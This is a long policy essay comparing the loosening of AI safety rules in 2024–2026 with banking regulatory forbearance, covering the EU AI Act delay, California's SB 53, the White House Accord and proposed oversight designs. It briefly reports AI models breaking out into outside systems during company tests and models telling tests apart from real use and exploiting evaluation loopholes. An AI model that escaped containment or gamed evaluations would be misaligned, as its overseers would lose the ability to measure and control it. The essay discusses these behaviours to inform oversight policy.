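Between 2024 and 2026, governments in Europe and the United States weakened or postponed several AI rules, nearly always before any company had to obey them. This happened even though changing a law is slower and more public than changing a company's safety framework, which Anthropic and OpenAI could each rewrite without anyone else's consent.

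Forbearance in the strict sense is leniency after a breach, such as American thrift supervisors showed to institutions that were already breaking the rules. Competition can also lead a legislature to soften a bill or postpone the date on which a law starts to apply, but this spares companies a duty they don't yet have.

Political support for AI safety had weakened by 2025. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, observes that the G7 countries' statement on AI that year never used the word "safety". Kraus mainly blames the new Trump administration, but also rivalry with China and industry lobbying. France's support had weakened earlier. It had proposed extending the European Union's draft AI law to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for self-regulation. By then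 France had a promising AI company, Mistral, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, was warning that compliance costs could kill the company.

### Europe's Digital Omnibus

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, with duties for general-purpose models and a plan to phase the law in. Its most demanding rules cover "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or running critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

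| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as software for screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
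| Ban on systems that make intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Sweden's prime minister called in 2025 for the Act to be paused, and Kraus reports that the Trump administration lobbied against its implementation. That July, dozens of large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, ruled out any pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one.

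The official case for delay was mostly practical. The Act states its requirements in general terms and relies on technical standards to specify which tests and records will satisfy them, but those standards were late. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the postponement allows time to put standards, guidelines and national authorities in place before enforcement begins. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists a second aim, reducing the regulatory burden, which is part of the argument about competitiveness.

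Missing standards are a good reason for delay, because they would trouble a careful company as much as a careless one. The Commission's first draft tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, according to FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. The final law has fixed dates instead, as the leasing industry's federation Leaseurope explains. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and nobody can push them back by finishing a standard slowly, but the duties will not start early if the standards are ready early.

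Civil-liberties groups replied that the wider package, which also covered privacy law, would roll back fundamental rights. Employers and lenders were already using such systems, so the people they assessed would wait another 16 months for protection. The delay may also have a lasting effect, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems.

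National governments gave their final approval on 29 June 2026, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the August deadline. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines* calls this the very last minute. FoxxeLabs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026* pointed out that the August deadline was still law and would have applied automatically if the negotiations had overrun. A company that had spent two years preparing ended up no better off than one that had bet on a delay. This is the time inconsistency problem again, and companies now have less reason to believe that the new deadline of December 2027 will hold.

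The Omnibus also tightened some rules. It added the new bans and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The EU postponed rules about how employers, lenders and manufacturers use AI, but left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged. Those duties include assessing and reducing large-scale risks from the most capable models, and they are the closest to what companies promise in their own safety frameworks.

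The closest banking parallel is probably the new American standard on loan losses, which Congress let banks postpone in March 2020. In both cases the authorities kept the rule but delayed a new duty shortly before or after it was due to start.

### American state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release very large models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required yearly outside audits, let the attorney general sue, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected to the bill's design, arguing that a rule based on a model's size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous and would ignore how people used them. He also worried about driving away an industry that mattered to the state.

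Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, and every three months send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It also protects whistleblowers. New York also narrowed its RAISE Act, though without a veto. The legislature passed a strict version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

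| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
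| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | Never in this form | January 2027 |

SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $20 million for a model trained with $200 million of computing power. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A $1 million fine is unlikely to exceed what a company can gain by releasing a model early, so SB 53 has to work mainly through publicity.

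Both states gave up the power to forbid a release but kept disclosure requirements. Anthropic changed its policy in much the same way when it dropped its promise to pause and added risk reports. But the states had no such rules to begin with. Developers in California could ignore their own frameworks without breaking any AI safety law until 2026, when following them became a legal requirement.

SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework says. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer breaks the law if it releases a model without a safeguard its framework promises, but not if it removes the promise first. The law therefore discourages companies from quietly ignoring their commitments but still allows them to remove those commitments openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Outsiders can at least test the reasons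 a company gives for the change.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), the law takes effect in January 2027 and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits were one of the main provisions California lost with SB 1047. New York's amended act had also added an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. By November, New York had opened registration for the developers the act covers. The state laws got weaker before enactment, but legislators have mostly added to them since.

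### Federal attempts to override the states

The larger threat to these laws came from the federal government. In 2025 Congress considered barring most state AI laws without passing any federal ones in their place. The Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The order can direct federal agencies to sue states or withhold money from them, but only Congress or a court can override a state law.

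Later proposals to limit state AI laws offered something in exchange. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

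By September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws but let the federal government block the release of an unsafe model. Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests and had not published the bill's text. Such a bill could make national rules stricter than any state's. No override had become law by early December, and SB 53 was still in force.

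Competition had a clearer effect on the federal government's plans for testing. A draft order published by Politico in May 2026 would have given officials 90 days to examine the most advanced models before release. Trump postponed the signing because he feared the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. PPC Land attributes the postponement to industry pushback, including from the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI. The order Trump signed in June allows up to a month for testing, and companies can refuse to take part. In August the government and the main developers agreed on a voluntary testing framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has broken or relaxed its rules.

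### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term Trump prefers for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits:

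1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from entering other people's systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

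The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The document says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of the measures were already normal practice at the six companies.

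Outside audit was potentially the most valuable addition, since evidence from Sweden and the euro area suggests that people with no past decisions to defend find more losses. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what makes one independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could presumably be hired to assess them. Desai runs a business that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter definitions, but the Accord does lack them.

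The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed with a White House task force to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. These dates make the promises easier to check, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

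Voluntary agreements can also lapse. In 2024, leading AI companies signed a pledge at the Munich Security Conference to limit AI's risks to elections. It expired at the end of that year, and Kraus found no effort to replace it at the next conference. A government task force is following up on the new Accord, which should help as long as the White House stays interested.

### The response to the cyberattacks of 2026

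Banking crises usually led governments to relax rules. AI caused alarm in two ways in 2026. In the summer, models belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems during the companies' own tests, including in the break-in at Hugging Face. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) says Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI.

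Neither seems to have led any government to loosen an AI safety rule. Europe's postponement and the shorter American review period were settled before the autumn attacks, and their supporters cited missing standards and competitiveness. The new European bans took effect on schedule in December, though they have little to do with hacking.

The companies' own incidents did produce demands for stricter rules. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A break-in that began in a test and injured nobody would probably not count as a critical safety incident under the law. The law's definition, as summarised by Regulatory Oversight (2025), mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceptively gets around its developer's controls, but only outside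 testing and only if this significantly increases catastrophic risk.

The federal government responded to these failures mainly with the Accord, which relied on promises, while states had laws. The autumn attacks are harder to connect with any change in AI rules. The British agency found that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access, and that ordinary good security would stop nearly all of what it had seen. Rules for the largest developers would do little about attackers who use open models from elsewhere, so officials, unsurprisingly, mainly issued warnings.

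Punishing an AI company after an accident also does less immediate harm than closing a bank in a panic, because nobody loses their savings. This may change if hospitals or power companies come to depend on one developer's models for defence, but in 2026 officials could be strict without making the emergency worse.

### Alleged breaches in California

California is the best place to look for forbearance in the strict sense, because SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and outsiders have already accused a company of breaking it. The first accusation, in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Fortune, 2026). In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged a second breach, saying that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over a model, but had not done so for its Astra releases (Forlini,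 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

These are allegations, and the first depended on an ambiguous passage in OpenAI's framework. Only the attorney general can seek the fines, since the law gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. An attorney general who decided to overlook a breach would not have to announce the decision.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Federal investigators were also looking at OpenAI and other developers by then, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

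On 15 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also calls the company a public nuisance, an old legal claim against activities that harm the public at large (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Under this claim, a court can order the defendant to stop or to pay for reducing the danger, without SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation.

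Suing one of the state's most valuable companies within months of an incident is the opposite of what the Bank Board did with Lincoln Savings. But winning the case or holding out for strict settlement terms is harder than filing it, and OpenAI can afford a long lawsuit.

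## What the banking and AI cases share, where they differ and which designs carry over

The table compares nine cases in which an authority or a company relaxed a safety rule, or arguably did.

| Case | Rule | Pressure | Who could relax it | What they did | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American thrifts, 1980–89 | Capital of 5% | High interest rates; too little money to close insolvent thrifts | Bank Board, Congress | Cut the requirement, loosened the accounting, then ignored breaches | Interest rates would fall | Delay roughly doubled the cost, by two estimates |
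| Japanese banks, 1992–2002 | Reporting of bad loans; minimum capital | Falling land and share prices; voters opposed to rescues | Finance Ministry, later the supervisory agency | Let banks delay losses and choose favourable values | Banks could absorb losses over time | Zombie lending; a crisis in 1997 |
| Loans to developing countries, 1982–89 | Reserves against doubtful loans | Debtor countries could not pay on time | American bank supervisors | Did not require large reserves | Most of the largest banks might have counted as insolvent | No large bank failed because of the loans; debtor countries took a decade or more to recover |
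| European accounting, 2008 | No moving assets out of the trading category | Falling prices; a looser American rule | IASB, under threat from the European Commission | Allowed backdated moves | Equal treatment with American banks | Small gains in capital; the banks that gained stayed weak |
| American accounting, 2009 | Full write-down of lasting losses | Bank losses; threats from Congress | FASB | Let banks keep part of the loss out of income | Market prices overstated the losses | Smaller charges to income |
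| Leverage ratio, 2020–21 | Capital against all assets | The pandemic | Federal Reserve | Left out the safest assets for a year | To support lending and the bond market | Ended on schedule; few failures, with heavy public aid |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Rivals; models close to a threshold | Anthropic | Dropped the promise to pause | Rivals would carry on; the old rules were too rigid | Company declared a threshold met in November, with no required halt |
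| OpenAI, August 2026 | Halt at the Critical level until standards exist | A close race, soon after a security failure | OpenAI | Paused only part of the work | New safeguards were sufficient | Release within four weeks, with stronger safeguards |
| EU AI Act, 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems | Worries about competitiveness | EU legislators | Postponed the duties by 12 to 16 months | Technical standards were late | Too early to tell |

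In all nine cases, the body that relaxed the rule had written it or enforced it, and acted when the rule was becoming harder to keep. The reason given was often at least partly true. Interest rates did fall, the European standards were late, and Anthropic's rivals would probably have carried on without it. Competition played a part in four cases, including all three AI ones. The outcomes vary too much to support a general claim that relaxing a rule ends badly.

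The table also can't show how often rules weaken under pressure, because it leaves out the rules that held. Sweden kept its capital minimum through its banking crisis, and the EU left its duties for general-purpose models in place. The AI cases are too recent for anyone to know how much harm will follow.

### Where the comparison fails

Bank capital is easier to measure than AI capability. Capital is a sum of money, and examiners who disagree about it can go through the loans one by one, while capability thresholds depend on disputed tests. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, fell on both sides of the company's threshold, depending on the method. Models, unlike loans, can also behave differently when they are being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use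 and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

Safety commitments are more likely to erode when the tests are disputed, because a company can loosen a threshold through a series of defensible choices about how to test. Careful wording can offset some of this. OpenAI tightened security around Astra when it could not rule out that the model was Critical, so uncertainty about the tests led to more caution.

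Banks also answer to a supervisor with the power to close them, while AI companies mostly judge their own compliance. This too makes AI companies' safety commitments more likely to erode, because a company can weaken them without outside approval. The Bank Board's record with the thrifts suggests that a supervisor only partly solves this problem.

Banks usually break capital rules when they are weak, whereas an AI company reaches a capability threshold because its product has improved. A successful company can afford a delay and has a lot to lose from a disaster, which should make it less likely to weaken its commitments. But it also gives up more revenue by complying, because the model it must hold back is often the one customers want most. A company that has fallen far behind is more like an insolvent thrift, with a similar reason to gamble, in its case on a hasty release.

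The American government could pay for the thrifts' losses years later, but no payment would undo an engineered epidemic. Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. An AI disaster might be too large for anyone to learn from it afterward. That is a reason for strict rules, but rare disasters give little warning. If each release carried a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, a company would have about an 82 percent chance of making ten releases safely, and it would then seem to have been right to relax its rules. Rare, catastrophic harms therefore probably make safety commitments more likely to erode and make that erosion more dangerous.

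A banking crisis pushes supervisors towards leniency because closing banks adds to the damage. AI accidents have so far created pressure for strictness instead, which makes safety commitments less likely to weaken for a while, but that pressure has been modest at the federal level. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's warnings were meeting political resistance in Washington. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown in September.

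### Seven designs from banking

| Design | AI version | Nearest existing example | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic triggers | A test score that bars certain uses of a model until an outsider lifts the bar | OpenAI's halt at the Critical level | The company changes the test or disputes the score |
| Outside measurement | An evaluator tests the strongest system in use inside the company | METR's reviews of Anthropic | The company limits what the evaluator can see or publish |
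| Distance from the regulated | A public body chooses the evaluators, pays them from a levy and rotates them | Illinois's independent audits, due from 2028 | Evaluators hope for jobs or further work at the companies |
| Money set aside beforehand | A deposit that the company loses if it releases a model without the promised safeguards | None | The deposit is smaller than the gain from an early release |
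| End dates on waivers | The strict rule returns after 60 days unless an outside body renews the waiver | The EU's fixed dates for its postponed duties | Routine renewal |
| Published reasons | The company explains each change and keeps reporting results on the old test | California's SB 53; OpenAI's biology results for Astra | Vague reasons and redacted evidence |
| Review after failure | An independent report on what the company and its regulator knew, and when | METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | The review covers only accidents that cause serious harm |

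Triggers for intervention in American banks often came too late because they relied on the banks' own accounts. A trigger based on an AI model's capabilities would have the same weakness if it relied on the company's own tests, so outside measurement is the first design to build.

In a banking crisis, paying depositors reduces the harm of closing a bank. When an AI company delays a model, however, the main cost is lost business, and a public fund that covered this loss would reward companies for building models they could not release safely. A deposit that the company forfeits if it releases a model early would instead act as a penalty. If releasing two months early is worth $600 million, a company that forfeits a $200 million deposit still gains $400 million, so the deposit has to exceed $600 million.

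End dates on waivers may work less well for AI companies than for banks. The Federal Reserve could end its exclusion on time in 2021 because the worst strains had passed, but a company that gets a waiver because of competition will still face competition when the waiver runs out.

Publishing commitments and reasons may make it harder for a company to defend itself in court after an accident if it dropped a safeguard that its competitors kept, an effect that banking does not suggest. According to Wildeford, courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do.

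Reviews of AI incidents need to cover near misses. American bank reviews begin when a loss passes a set amount, but a similar threshold for AI could miss incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody and did little economic damage. METR investigated the break-in anyway, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites it as one of two reasons for slowing down.

### A trigger ladder for AI research

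Suppose Congress put a federal agency in charge of models that can do AI research. An outside evaluator gives each model 100 research tasks that its developer has never seen and scores it by the number it completes to an expert's standard. The cut-offs in the table are invented, since nobody knows yet where they should be. Some of the restrictions come from AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, which suggests limits that inspectors could place on automated research.

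| Score | Restrictions that apply at once | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 59 | AI agents may not do research unattended for more than eight hours | Submit a plan for safeguards within 30 days |
| 60 to 79 | The model also may not start training runs, approve releases or help build its successor | Have safeguards that pass an outside test within 90 days |
| 80 or more | All training and use stop, except for safety testing | Satisfy the agency that the model is safe, with no time limit on the halt |

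The agency's director decides whether to accept the plan and whether the safeguards have passed, and signs each decision by name. A waiver also needs the consent of a second agency that would have to deal with an accident, such as the one that defends government computer networks. The waiver lapses after 60 days.

A model scores 57 on 1 March, so the company has until 31 March to submit its plan. On 1 May a new version scores 64. The company can no longer use that version to help build its successor, and its safeguards must pass the outside test by 30 July. If the safeguards fail, the model moves to the top rung whatever its score, much as happens to an American bank without an acceptable plan. The company may then ask for a waiver because a rival has released a similar model. The director can grant one only if he or she publishes the reasons and the second agency agrees.

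The simplest way for a company to evade the ladder is to submit a weaker system than its researchers use. A model that scores 64 with the company's best tools might score 55 with basic ones and stay on the lowest rung. This can happen without intent to cheat, as it did in some of Anthropic's early tests. The evaluator would have to test the system the researchers use and check the score against records of how much research it does. The restrictions should also apply to groups of models working together, or the company could divide the work among several models that each score below 40.

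Many failing American banks skipped the first trigger. A model could do the same by jumping from 35 to 70 in one training run, so the evaluator also needs to test during training. Even a well-run ladder would sometimes hold back a harmless model.

### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei's proposals have become stricter over 2026. In June, Amodei wanted a regulator modelled on the one for aviation, with power to block or reverse releases. The November outline extends that power to training inside the company. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

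1. Companies assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outside testers examine models, with power to block both release and training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
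5. Capability thresholds block the training or release of models whose safety and security have not kept up.

The outline would fix the main weakness of company frameworks by moving the decision outside the company. It also fits Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to pause, since a law would bind Anthropic's American rivals too.

The evaluators follow the example of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, but examiners who stay with one institution may come to see it as its managers do. *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GAO again raised concerns that the FDIC does not require the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate. Access is also of little use if evaluators cannot press their criticisms. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on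 the Senate Banking Committee has objected to recent policies that make it harder for bank examiners to press theirs.

The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. The time gained by waiting depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose the next model needs 120 days of work at the current speed, and researchers keep working at that speed until the wait ends.

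| Wait | Days to build the next model if the new one doubles research speed | Days if it makes research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 12 |
| 14 days | 67 | 25 |
| 60 days | 90 | 66 |
| 90 days | 105 | 93 |

A 90-day wait would add only 45 days if the new model doubled the speed of research, but 81 days if it made research ten times as fast. The rule would therefore slow companies most when progress was most dangerous. A company could weaken the rule by splitting one large advance into several small ones, none of which counted as "significantly" more capable.

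Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay progress much less. Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the waits would add up to 84 days over six generations of models, assuming that all progress stops during each one. If research continued at half the speed the new model allows, the total delay would be 42 days. Häggström wants companies to stop building such systems, and objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

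Critics of regulation also object to the outline. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 10 percent of a company's revenue of $500 million, but only 0.1 percent of a revenue of $50 billion. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks also worried about the many small custom models that businesses use. Limiting the law to frontier models mostly addresses that worry, but it leaves out small models that people can download and strip of safeguards, and it doesn't help a new company trying to catch up with the leaders.

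Critics also have a reason to be suspicious of Amodei's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A rule that slows everyone equally tends to preserve the leader's advantage. But Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which a company trying to escape strict rules would be unlikely to request.

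The details of a proposal are better evidence of capture than who made it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal gave much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure capabilities, define thresholds or assess models. A law written that way would remove existing state rules before the federal rules replacing them could work.

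Amodei's outline also leaves much of that detail open and has had a cool reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). However, OpenAI's leaders published a similar call on the same day for shared limits that would require companies to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

### Self-regulation and insurance

American stock exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that oversees stockbrokers, write and enforce rules for their members under government supervision. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes a similar body for AI companies. It could require that experts try to break a model's safeguards before release. Each company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the supervising agency approves. Company researchers would help write the audit rules, and industry funding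 would let the body pay market wages.

The pay matters because thrifts regularly hired away the Bank Board's underpaid examiners. But the thrifts also owned the regional banks whose presidents supervised them, and a board full of AI companies would pose a similar risk. If six companies each had a seat, the board would need at least seven independent directors to outvote them. Mark replies that any scheme risks capture and that companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying. That is a fair reason to try the idea, but not to give every company a vote on how strictly the body enforces its rules.

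Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to check on AI companies. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 0.1 percent yearly risk of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $100 million. A safeguard that costs $300 million a year and halves the risk would save society $500 million but the company only $50 million, so the company has no financial reason to adopt it. If the company had to insure the whole $1 trillion at a premium equal to the expected loss, the safeguard would cut that premium by $500 million a year, which is more than the safeguard costs.

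No private insurer could pay out $1 trillion, so the incentive would be weaker in practice. Insurance can also make companies careless, since someone else bears the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers reduce harm only when their monitoring and pricing outweigh that effect. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged superficial compliance.

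Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own together. Each company would then have a reason to watch the others, because it would share their losses. Trout would not let a company meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. He works for a firm that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research. His proposal is most useful for accidents whose damages are very large but could still be paid. For anything worse, insurance helps only if the insurer's inspections prevent it.

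### Agreements between companies

Companies could also escape the race by agreeing to slow down together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms of cooperation, including joint testing, sharing accident reports, and an agreement to pause development if a model crosses a safety threshold. An agreed pause would relieve competitive pressure the most, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce.

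An agreement to slow down already carries legal risk. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei first called for a slowdown and the heads of rival companies publicly agreed, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They argue that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but a company that does so loses customers to its rivals, which is the problem an agreement would solve.

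Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed exempting AI companies from antitrust law, though many wanted the authorities to issue guidance or say in advance whether they would challenge a particular plan. One respondent warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that the law lets authorities weigh safety against lost competition. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

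Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing and accident reports, which don't have to limit what any company sells. A pause that companies agree on among themselves is harder to protect without an exemption. A pause required by statute would largely avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its competitors.
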